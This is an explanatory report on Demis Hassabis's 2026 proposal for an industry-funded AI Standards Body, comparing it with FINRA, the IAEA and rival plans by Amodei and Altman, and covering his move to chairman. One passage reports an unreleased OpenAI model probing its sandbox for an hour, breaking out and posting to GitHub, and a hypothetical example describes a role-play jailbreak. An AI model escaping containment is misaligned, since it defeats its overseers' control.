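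His critics mostly wanted someone other than the companies to have the final say over the pass mark. Thomas's scheme would give a federal agency the last word on rules. The agency could also demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, proposes that CAISI set a minimum standard for all evaluators. Both schemes would still use the companies' knowledge.

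Even a neutral examiner would have trouble assessing frontier models. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom had senior AI jobs at the NSA and NIST, wrote that there is no settled way to do it. Evaluators often leave out how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the system. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's procedures and continuing checks instead of a single model on a single day, and would describe early results as provisional. Assessment is probably getting harder. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Testing every three months would help only if somebody could write good new tests that quickly.

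The Standards Body would also be an attractive target for spies, because it would hold unreleased models from every leading company and a list of their most dangerous abilities. Nguyen and colleagues point out that FINRA's examiners have never handled anything comparable. They propose sorting the results from the start into public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details, so that the government does not gradually classify everything.

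### One model, before and after the tests become compulsory

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, plans to release a model called Heron on 1 June, while testing is still voluntary. Heron scores above the benchmark thresholds, so Larkfield gives it to the Standards Body on 2 May, 30 days ahead. Hassabis wrote "up to" 30 days, so Larkfield could also have waited until late May, although Kahn describes the period as "at least" 30 days.

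The essay names the areas to test but not the tests, so the ones here are made up. Examiners ask Heron to break into a copy of a company's network. Specialists at a National Laboratory test how much it can help with a dangerous virus. Others give it a long programming task with a forbidden shortcut, to see whether it takes the shortcut and, if so, admits it. Heron behaves honestly, but one examiner gets past its safeguards with an elaborate role-playing story, and it gives useful advice on growing the virus.

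On 20 May the examiners tell Larkfield what they found. The company can repair the safeguards, postpone the launch, or release Heron on 1 June as it is. Hassabis proposed no penalty for the last choice, and he did not say that the Standards Body would publish its findings. Larkfield's managers might still delay, out of conscience or because they fear a scandal or another Friday letter from the government. But they would be under pressure not to delay if a competitor were launching the same week.

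In August a user finds another way around Heron's safeguards. Larkfield would be expected to work with the Standards Body on a fix, because Hassabis wanted the companies' duties to continue after release when a vulnerability is critical.

A year later the government has made the tests compulsory. Hassabis thought this could happen quickly once the testing had proved "effective and robust", though he did not say who would judge that. Larkfield submits Heron 2, and this time the model faces several tests that its engineers have never seen. It fails the biology test, so Larkfield cannot deploy it in the United States. The company trains Heron 2 to refuse requests like those in the test, adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and submits it again. It passes and goes on sale three weeks late.

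The essay describes no appeal procedure for Larkfield to use if it thought the examiners had made a mistake. It also sets no deadline for the second review, which could matter a great deal to a company losing customers every day. Thomas called enforcement the least developed part of all the proposals. He would begin with negotiations to fix the problem, and let a company appeal any formal decision to the board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court.

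While Heron 2 is waiting, Larkfield can release it in any country whose laws allow it. Its engineers can also use the model to help design Heron 3. And the company can sell Heron Mini, a cheaper model that scores below the thresholds, without showing it to anyone.

### Models that stay inside the company

Heron 2's work on its successor is an example of what worries many AI safety researchers most. Hassabis also warned about systems that improve themselves, and said safeguards were needed to keep control of them. But he tied the review to a model's release, and the requirement to pass it to deployment in the US market. A company that kept its best model for its own use might never have to submit it.

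A model can cause trouble before it is released. In July, Kahn reported on an unreleased OpenAI model that was given conflicting instructions about where to post a result. One was to post it on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, but OpenAI was running the model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The model spent an hour looking for weaknesses in the sandbox, broke out and posted the result. OpenAI suspended use of the model and developed new safeguards. A review 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the breakout.

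Thomas would extend the safety tests to models that only their developer uses, and examine how companies choose their data, train their models and monitor them afterwards. He would also have each company appoint safety officers to report emerging risks directly to the Standards Body's board. These officers would help because outsiders may not know an internal model exists.

Nguyen and colleagues say each developer currently grants access for one release at a time, under a confidentiality agreement. They would write access to internal systems into the same long-term contracts as the funding, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Anthropic has voluntarily promised something similar. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it said it planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and let them see roughly what its own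 risk assessors see.

A recent case shows both the value and the limits of such promises. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, but readers must then trust METR's judgement. A standing regulator with cleared staff could at least show the evidence to its government supervisor.

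### Legal authority

The voluntary stage needs little new law, which is probably why Hassabis could tell Axios he hoped the Standards Body would be working before the end of the year. He gave no date in the essay. Thomas suggested the president could start with the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence without breaking antitrust rules. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met the resulting standards.

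Thomas acknowledged that compulsory testing would need an act of Congress. Kahn wrote that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. This leaves out laws that set up similar arrangements under other agencies, such as the one for the electricity grid, but none of those laws covers AI.

The Constitution also limits how much government power Congress can hand to private organisations. Courts usually accept such arrangements if a public agency keeps the final authority. Frazier describes a 2024 case brought by the brokerage firm Alpine Securities, in which a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Barring a company's main product from the American market could be as serious as expulsion, so a compulsory Standards Body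 would probably need a similar government review.

Frazier thought this undermined the case for copying FINRA, because the supervision needed to make the arrangement constitutional would bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. He pointed to finance as an example. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door in the hope that nobody would need it. Congress greatly strengthened the SEC's powers in 1975, and the agency has since been much more involved in running the system.

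His alternative was several smaller private bodies, each under an agency that already knows its subject. One for cybersecurity might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. Any decision to punish a company or block a model would stay with the government, or take effect only after a prompt government review. Specialized bodies would bring more expertise to each test, but a general-purpose model would need testing by several of them. It is also unclear which existing agency would handle deception or escape from human control, the dangers that most distinguish AI from other technologies.

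The Washington Examiner reads the same history more hopefully. FINRA changed its procedure after the appeals court's ruling, and in April 2026 a lower federal court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. Hoefer concluded that a private body could test models and recommend action as long as a federal agency could rewrite its rules and review serious penalties before they took effect. He also noted a precedent for starting with a voluntary system: Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983. He would let any compulsory system expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

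The courts seem to have left room for a compulsory Standards Body, provided that the government makes the final decision on blocking a release. Hassabis's phrase "federally overseen" is compatible with that. But the supervising agency would need enough technical staff to disagree with the Standards Body, so the government would still have to build its own expertise.

### Open models and foreign developers

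Hassabis wanted the rules to cover all frontier models from any country, whether or not their developers published them. He told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have today's hacking abilities and much more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. He also stressed the dangers of more powerful private models in the future.

His process would work poorly for openly published models, since nobody can recall or repair the copies that people have downloaded. Anyone with enough skill can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. The leading private models may be well ahead by the time open models develop a dangerous ability, so a threshold based on the leading models could exempt the open ones. A foreign developer with no American business would have little reason to ask for a review.

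Thomas would put the duty on American companies instead. Cloud providers and other businesses could offer a foreign model only if it had passed testing. The supervising agency could test some open models at public expense and list the approved ones, and any business using one would have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards. He admitted that a determined individual could still get an unapproved model, but he thought businesses accounted for most of the use and much of the risk. Businesses probably matter less to the danger Hassabis described, since a terrorist group could download a model and run it privately.

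Foreign companies would have to follow the rules without any vote on them. Thomas thought this was normal because foreign companies already list their shares in New York on those terms, and because foreign nationals could not get the security clearances for the most sensitive tests. Nguyen and colleagues expected Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and they would reserve seats for allied governments from the start.

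A large market's rules can still spread to other countries. Kahn pointed out that many countries' drug regulators rely on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration, and a respected Standards Body might gain similar influence. But a government that built a powerful model for its own army would not be trying to sell it to Americans, so the Standards Body would have no power over it.

Another concern is that certification would burden American startups. Axios noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. The exemption for less capable models addresses most of this concern. Thomas added that for a startup that did reach the frontier, the cost of taking part would be tiny compared with its computing bill.

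### Whether the plan is equal to the danger

Some of the strongest critics agreed with Hassabis that AGI might be near and thought his plan far too weak for that reason. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), wanted governments to ban its development rather than give the industry regulatory powers. Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, said that voluntary standards were much too little if Hassabis was right about the speed and size of the change, and he wanted a halt under a long-term international treaty. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that Hassabis had a plan for finding out whether models are dangerous but none for what to do next.

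Soares's complaint is fair for the voluntary stage, when Larkfield could ignore the examiners' findings, but less so for the later stage, when a dangerous model could not be sold in the United States. Hassabis also wrote that the Standards Body could become stricter if necessary, and could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. Coordinating a slowdown is potentially the body's greatest power, but he mentioned it in only part of one sentence. He did not say what would trigger a slowdown, who would order it, or exactly what the companies would stop doing.

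Scher doubted that the Standards Body could impose a slowdown or check that companies were complying. He is probably right about the body as Hassabis described it. Training takes place inside a company, often months before a release, and the Standards Body would first see a model when it was nearly ready to sell. To verify a slowdown, the body would need to know what was running in the companies' data centres.

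Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting voluntarily, but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards. Setting a date for the move to compulsory rules would improve the proposal, because otherwise the companies would help decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory.

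Kahn defended the plan mainly on political grounds. The Trump administration had repeatedly said that it did not want to license AI, and he thought an industry-funded body that was voluntary at first might be the most it would accept. Another argument for the plan is that a treaty to halt or slow AI would need inspectors who could tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, and the Standards Body would start training such people now. The risk is that politicians would decide the new body was dealing with the problem and do nothing more.

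### Compared with the IAEA

Hassabis hoped for shared international standards but did not describe an institution to carry them out. The table compares his proposal with the IAEA.

| | Standards Body, as proposed | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | US federal oversight, with no treaty | A treaty among governments |
| Who comes under it | Companies with frontier models | States that sign safeguards agreements |
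| Who governs it | Technical experts, open-source representatives and others | Member governments |
| Who pays | Mostly industry | Member governments |
| What it checks | A model's abilities and behaviour before release | Whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use |
| Where it checks | Not specified; companies hand over their models | At nuclear sites, with cameras and seals between visits |
| What happens after a failure | At first nothing compulsory, later no deployment in the US | A report to member states and the Security Council |
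| Power to slow development | Could coordinate a slowdown | None |

The Standards Body would be stronger than the IAEA within the United States, where it could eventually keep a product off the market, but much weaker abroad. It would have no right to enter any laboratory, American or foreign, and would see only what companies chose or were required to submit. The IAEA had a similar weakness before the Additional Protocol. An undeclared model would be harder to find than an undeclared uranium plant, because the plant leaves traces.

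An AI inspectorate would also need something to measure, and in several proposals for international agreements this is computing power, because advanced chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide. backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's December disclosure is a problem for these proposals. If a company can build a leading model with less than 10^26 operations, including the later stages of training, inspectors have to track much smaller clusters of chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said this only of most of its 2026 models, so the most powerful ones may have used more. Counting chips could still help to detect the largest projects, but inspectors could not assume that all smaller ones were safe.

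The two organisations also offer different rewards. The IAEA offers nuclear assistance, while Hassabis offered prestige and, later, access to American customers. Neither would mean much to a Chinese laboratory that sells mainly in China. Altman's rival plan would add access to frontier models, which is closer to the IAEA's original bargain.

Hassabis's design fits most easily with the international arrangement in Google's June paper, in which countries recognise each other's test results. Thomas also thought this was the best long-term answer to foreign models. It would spare companies from taking similar tests in twenty countries, and it could begin with a few allies. But each government would examine its own companies, and rival governments would have to trust the results, whereas the IAEA sends international inspectors so that governments don't have to take each other's word.

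## His talks with officials and other AI leaders, spring to August 2026

Axios reported in its interview with Hassabis that he had been promoting the plan privately for months before he published his essay, and that he had briefed the Trump administration, the heads of other AI laboratories and European officials. Axios gave no names or dates, but "months" before mid-July suggests that he started in the spring. If so, he was probably promoting the plan before the government forced Fable 5 offline in June, which he called "a bit of a wake-up call".

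"The noises I've been hearing are very positive," Hassabis told Axios. He was talking only about the administration, and what he described was well short of a promise. Axios did not report how the Europeans had responded.

Some outside evidence suggests that officials were interested. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a similar proposal. But a White House official told Bloomberg that the administration was considering several proposals, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* described officials that week as publicly resisting anything like "an FDA for AI" while privately admitting that they could no longer leave the industry entirely alone. Hassabis's plan offered them a middle course. His optimism was therefore reasonable, though he also had an interest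 in making the plan sound close to agreed.

### The Wall Street Journal's account

Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that early in the summer Hassabis had discussed parts of his plan with senior officials, including Bessent and Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior technology advisers, according to 凤凰网's Chinese account of the story. The two officials' names became public on 12 August, a week after Hassabis gave up the chief executive post. The sources also said he had been spending more and more time on creating an organisation to work out safety mechanisms and best practices for developing AGI. He compared this organisation to the IAEA in conversations with his peers.

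Bessent was an obvious person to approach because Trump's June order gave the Treasury a role in designing the voluntary framework. Kahn reported that people in Washington believed CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, was losing influence in a fight over which agency should lead on AI. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months in the job.

Bloomberg's story about Bessent makes the Journal's more believable, but both relied on unnamed sources, possibly the same ones. It is also unclear who influenced whom. Bessent could have taken the FINRA idea from Hassabis, Google's June paper or Thomas's April article, or thought of it himself, since a Treasury secretary knows FINRA well. The Journal is the only source for the conversation with Kratsios.

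The claim about Hassabis's time has better support. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff on 5 August that Hassabis had been "spending a lot of his time engaging externally". Pichai published the memo as Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, but did not say whom Hassabis had been meeting or what they had discussed. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, cites two people who said he had been handing over daily work for at least a year. He could have spent some of that time on the watchdog plan, but Albergotti's sources also mentioned his enthusiasm for drug discovery.

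Hassabis did not respond to the Journal. A Google spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the meetings, but said that the safety of advanced models was essential to society and that Hassabis was uniquely well placed to advance it. The spokesperson added that he had chosen his new role to concentrate on scientific breakthroughs and the future of AGI. Two days after the Journal's story, Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) went further and presented his move as a way to press for independent oversight.

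Axios called the essay a personal manifesto, but Google had published its own plan for an industry regulator on 25 June, at about the time he was seeing officials, so Bessent and Kratsios could hardly have treated him as a disinterested scientist. The heads of the other laboratories had to judge a rival's plan for regulating them. Neither Axios nor 凤凰网 identifies which of them he spoke to in private, but their aims are much easier to establish because the two most important published their own plans.

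### The lunch at Evian

Several of these people met on 17 June at the G7 summit in Evian, France, where heads of government had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Hassabis, Amodei and Altman attended. Trump brought Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, according to a CNBC report reposted by the blog The Greek Courier (2026). Five days earlier, Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

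The group discussed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, that could set global standards for advanced models. Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7* credits the idea to Altman, who sat next to Trump and was the first executive to speak. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters afterwards that the countries and businesses in the room were "coalescing" around such a forum for democracies. Lehane works for Altman, so he may have overstated the agreement.

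None of these reports says that Hassabis discussed his plan with Bessent at the lunch. He could easily have done so, and the date roughly fits the Journal's "early in the summer". The Dukakis Institute's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog* says only that his proposal followed the G7 discussions. The forum that Semafor describes would have governments as members, whereas Hassabis's proposed Standards Body would be an American organisation that examined companies' models.

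### What Amodei wanted

Amodei had set out his plan in June. He explained that until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and he thought detailed rules would probably have missed the important dangers. He changed his mind about the timing because of Mythos. An early version had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals.

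Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay of the same name, compared frontier models to aeroplanes. They are very useful but can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. He therefore wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft may fly. A qualified outsider would have to test each model for four dangers:

- help with cyberattacks
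- help with biological weapons
- escape from human control
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Fable 5 directive that same month gave Anthropic its own reason to want such limits.

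Anthropic would apply the rules only to models above its 10^25 threshold, and only if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on the developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Congress could override state AI laws only if the federal law was at least as strong.

Axios summarised Amodei's proposal as an FAA for AI that could block a model from the first day, which overstates its difference from Hassabis's plan. Amodei would let the testing be done by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. Anthropic also wrote that policymakers could begin with "a lighter-touch approach" and strengthen it as models and testing methods improved. The Standards Body could in principle be one of Amodei's authorised testers if the government could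 block a model based on its findings.

But Amodei imagined several testers, and Anthropic, in its summary, asks each developer to engage at least one. A company could then look for the most lenient tester, unless the government inspected them all carefully. Hassabis's single body would avoid this problem, but it would have no competitor to expose its mistakes.

Amodei also proposed an international coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and the machines for making them among its members and deny both to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, share the economic benefits of AI and defend one another against attacks that use it. He hoped these rewards would gradually attract less friendly countries and, ideally, the whole world. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would have less power over its members than the IAEA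 has over a state that has signed a safeguards agreement.

### What Altman wanted

Altman first addressed international coordination. In February, at the AI Impact Summit in India, he said the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI between countries. He particularly wanted it to be able to respond quickly to change, according to Outlook India's *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator* (2026). The IAEA is an odd model for a body that must respond quickly, given how slowly it moved in Iran's case.

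Sam Altman developed the idea in the Financial Times on 1 July, two weeks after the lunch at Evian. He proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others that would set standards and provide impartial analysis of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. It would also make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). *Global rules for artificial intelligence*, a report on the op-ed, adds that Altman drew on international aviation standards as well as the IAEA, and that he wanted to reduce unchecked commercial pressure on AI development.

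Access to the technology would give the forum its power. But OpenAI has a conflict of interest, because it sells the technology that countries would receive for following the rules, and countries may be able to get something similar elsewhere. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That month President Xi Jinping offered Chinese AI technology and training to developing nations in a speech in Shanghai. He also promoted China's own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. A government that dislikes the terms of an American forum could accept Xi's offer.

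OpenAI wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that many building blocks of a safety framework already existed in the United States, including CAISI's tests of models before release and new laws in California, New York and Illinois. This suggests that OpenAI would have preferred to build on CAISI, an existing government office, than to start a new private body.

### Whether the laboratory heads agreed

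Hassabis told Axios that the other main laboratory leaders agreed "at a high level" that this was where the industry needed to go. The public reaction to his essay seems to support his claim. Altman called the plan "thoughtful", and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box also supported it, though neither runs a leading AI laboratory.

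Elon Musk's support was more surprising, since he had helped found OpenAI partly out of fear that Google would control very powerful AI. He called the plan "certainly a good starting point for discussions". David Sacks, who has generally opposed regulating technology, saw merit in the plan and thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly, as Amodei wanted.

Hassabis himself may have been part of the appeal. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) suggests that the message had to come from someone who was hard to attack. Altman's critics see him as a mercenary, and Amodei's accuse him of spreading fear. Hassabis had a Nobel Prize and lived in London, away from most of Silicon Valley's quarrels. Even the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, had encouraging words for him.

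Analysts outside the laboratories were less impressed. Nader Henein, of the research firm Gartner, said that "self-regulation is not viable" because of the conflicts of interest it creates. The technology analyst Carmi Levy called the plan a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry determined to race ahead whatever the harm. Executives' praise does not rebut this criticism, because they would be expected to like a plan that gave their industry a large role in regulating itself.

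None of the praise for the essay quoted here committed a company to submit its models, pay for the new body or accept a bad result. Clark's remark is the most useful because he said what he thought everyone agreed on, which was that third parties should test AI systems and that the tests should help to develop standards that "feed into policy". That falls well short of support for a body that can keep a model out of the American market.

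The three published plans agree on somewhat more than this. Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all wanted the United States to take the lead and worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They wanted outsiders to examine the most capable models and leave most other AI alone. Hassabis and Amodei expected testing to become compulsory. The table shows where the plans differ.

| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
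|---|---|---|---|
| Where it would start | A new American body | An American law | An international forum led by the US |
| Who would assess models | The Standards Body, with federal agencies and laboratories | A government agency, or private testers it authorises | Independent experts working through the forum |
| Who could keep a model off the market | The Standards Body, under federal oversight, once tests are compulsory | The government | The forum could limit access to models and markets |
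| What would attract other countries | A share in international standards and AI's benefits | Chips, economic benefits and mutual defence | Access to frontier models |

The largest disagreement is about who could stop a release, which would matter most in an emergency. If examiners found that a popular model could help someone make a virus, and its developer disputed the result, Amodei would have the government decide. Under Hassabis's plan, the developer could go ahead during the voluntary stage, but later an industry-funded body with a federal supervisor would decide. Altman's forum could deny the model to members that broke the rules, but it is less clear how it would deal with an American company selling to Americans.

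The proposals also differed in how soon they could take effect. Hassabis hoped to have voluntary tests running within months, whereas the legal powers Anthropic wanted would need an act of Congress. A forum like Altman's would require negotiations among governments, which could easily take even longer.

Other AI leaders agreed with Hassabis at "a high level" if that means that outsiders should test frontier models and that the results should have consequences, but they had not accepted a FINRA for AI. He also spoke of the "major" laboratories, though at least one large American developer, Meta, had not yet taken a position. Axios had heard that Mark Zuckerberg was still writing his own memo. There is no sign that Hassabis consulted any Chinese laboratory, although his compulsory rules would have applied to Chinese models too.

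### What the IAEA comparison may have meant

The comparison to the IAEA was familiar in the industry well before Altman used it in 2026. OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, and Hassabis mentioned the agency to the Guardian that October. By the summer of 2026, it was a natural way for one lab head to describe a serious international watchdog to another.

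This makes it less likely that the Journal's sources confused Hassabis's plan with Altman's, although confusion is still possible because Altman's op-ed came out only six weeks before the Journal's story. 凤凰网 reports the comparison without Hassabis's reasons, so any explanation of what he meant is an interpretation.

He may have been thinking of a later, international stage. In his 2023 sketch, he had also put the equivalent of the IAEA last. At the end of the July essay, Hassabis hoped that the American effort would lead other countries to agree on how to manage the worst risks "while ensuring everyone has access to" AI's benefits. This is the closest the essay comes to describing an agency like the IAEA, which also combines control with access.

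He may instead have been thinking of the IAEA's less famous work on safety standards. Besides inspecting nuclear material, the agency publishes standards for reactors and other facilities, which most countries use as guidance. The Journal's sources described an organisation that would develop safety mechanisms and best practices, which sounds more like setting standards than carrying out inspections. Setting standards would also fit the voluntary stage of his plan.

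He may also have chosen the comparison to suit his listeners. The Journal's sources said that he used the nuclear comparison with peers, many of whom worry about a race between countries and would see the point of a nuclear watchdog. The administration disliked even domestic licensing and would probably have been much less receptive to an organisation in the United Nations system. FINRA, by contrast, was American, private and already familiar to the Treasury. Using different comparisons need not have been dishonest if he described the same body to both audiences.

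Hassabis most likely saw a body like the IAEA as the eventual goal and mentioned it to the people who would welcome it most. Amodei similarly thought that aviation was the right model for now, but that the most powerful systems might soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter control.

If this reading is correct, Hassabis's and Altman's positions were closer than the labels FINRA and IAEA suggest. Hassabis would start with tests in one country and hope others adopted them, while Altman would start by bringing countries together to agree on standards.

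## His move from chief executive to chairman in August 2026

At the end of the London working day on Wednesday 5 August, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai told Google DeepMind's staff that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to become the laboratory's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He remained head of Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company. Cai notes in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, a Reuters report from that day, that the title of chief scientist was new. An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai that Hassabis would have few people reporting to him and would work on research and strategy related to AGI's effects on society.

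Minutes later the staff learned that Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years at Google. His job was different from the one Hassabis was taking. Dean was founding Discovery Loop with three colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, which commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit. Google invested in it and will supply its computing. Dean told the New York Times that being outside a public company would let the team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

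Dean and Vinyals had led the development of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, with Noam Shazeer. Shazeer had left for OpenAI in June, so Google lost all three in about two months. The Information heard that Dean had become less central to Gemini by then, though employees still revered him. A Google spokesperson said Dean's departure and Hassabis's move were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

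### Who runs Google DeepMind now

Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations. He had worked there for 13 years and started its deep learning team. In the memo to staff, which Gruber (2026) quotes on the blog Daring Fireball, Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu would lead the laboratory "as SVP of Google DeepMind" (senior vice president) and would remain Google's chief AI architect. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, and Google DeepMind no longer has a chief executive of its own. Some reports, including one by 凤凰网, wrongly say that he succeeded Hassabis as chief executive.

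Kavukcuoglu had already been a senior vice president since June 2025, when Pichai gave him that rank along with the job of chief AI architect, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). He reported to Pichai in that job, but he also stayed on as chief technology officer under Hassabis, and he moved from London to California. He had two bosses for 14 months, until the August change left him with one. The change also put him in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

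Staff noticed that Hassabis's successor did not have the title of chief executive. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three anonymous DeepMind engineers who thought that Google was absorbing the laboratory and moving power to its Californian headquarters. One of them called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving and said that the laboratory would keep its own leadership and its freedom in research. Hassabis and many of the other leaders were staying in London. But the founders had spent years asking Google for more independence, and replacing a chief executive with one of Pichai's senior vice presidents does not seem to give them any.

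### Google's position that summer

In late 2025 Google had briefly led its AI rivals. Gemini 3, released that November, did so well that OpenAI declared an internal emergency. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google presented Gemini 3's successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised to release it in June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still in testing in August. Nolan counts three missed deadlines.

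Google had released some smaller models in the meantime. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked the best of these, Gemini 3.6 Flash, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. Google's main weakness was coding, where Albergotti put it about six months behind the leaders. An engineer traced the problem to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search business and trying to beat OpenAI at chatbots while its rivals worked on coding and agents. Google admitted it needed to improve in both areas.

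It was also losing people. In the same week that Shazeer went to OpenAI, John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, said he was joining Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, went there too. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals offered a great deal of money, some of it in shares of companies about to go public, and because they were tired of being behind. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time.

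Some of the discontent was unrelated to the race. In April Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June after arguing against it internally for months. Staff in London started a union drive in May.

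Google's own figures look much better than all this suggests. In July it reported quarterly revenue of $120 billion, up 24%, with cloud revenue up 82%. According to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026), Pichai announced in August that the Gemini app had passed 950 million monthly users and Google's open Gemma models had passed 900 million downloads. Gruber found the word "momentum" in three of the 30 sentences of Pichai's memo and suspected that a company with real momentum would not need to mention it so often.

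Google can make a lot of money without having the best model, because it owns data centres, designs its own chips and can put AI into products that billions of people already use. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic have to win on the quality of their models, whereas Google does not. But investors were nervous. Spending on equipment had pushed Google's free cash flow below zero for the first time since it went public in 2004, and Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on the day of the announcement. Google's position has changed since August, because it has released Gemini 4.

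### The order of events

Hassabis published his essay 22 days before the move and signed it as chief executive. The Wall Street Journal reported on his private talks a week after the move. Some earlier dates make it less clear that he gave up his job to work on the Standards Body, as these three alone would suggest.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Pichai makes Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect, reporting to him |
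| November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| Spring 2026 | Hassabis probably starts promoting his plan in private |
| June 2026 | Google misses its first date for Gemini 3.5 Pro; Shazeer and Jumper leave |
| 14 July 2026 | Hassabis publishes the essay |
| 5 August 2026 | Google announces the new roles |
| 12 August 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports his talks with officials |

In his memo, quoted in ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had "been long discussing" a role in which Hassabis could give his full attention to AGI's future. Albergotti's two sources said that Hassabis had been handing over daily work for at least a year, which fits well with Kavukcuoglu's promotion in June 2025. The handover therefore seems to have started well before Hassabis took his plan to Washington, though the plan could still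 have affected when he finished handing over.

Alphabet did not explain the timing. Hassabis, his colleagues and outside commentators have offered or implied three explanations, and more than one could be true.

### More time for science and AGI

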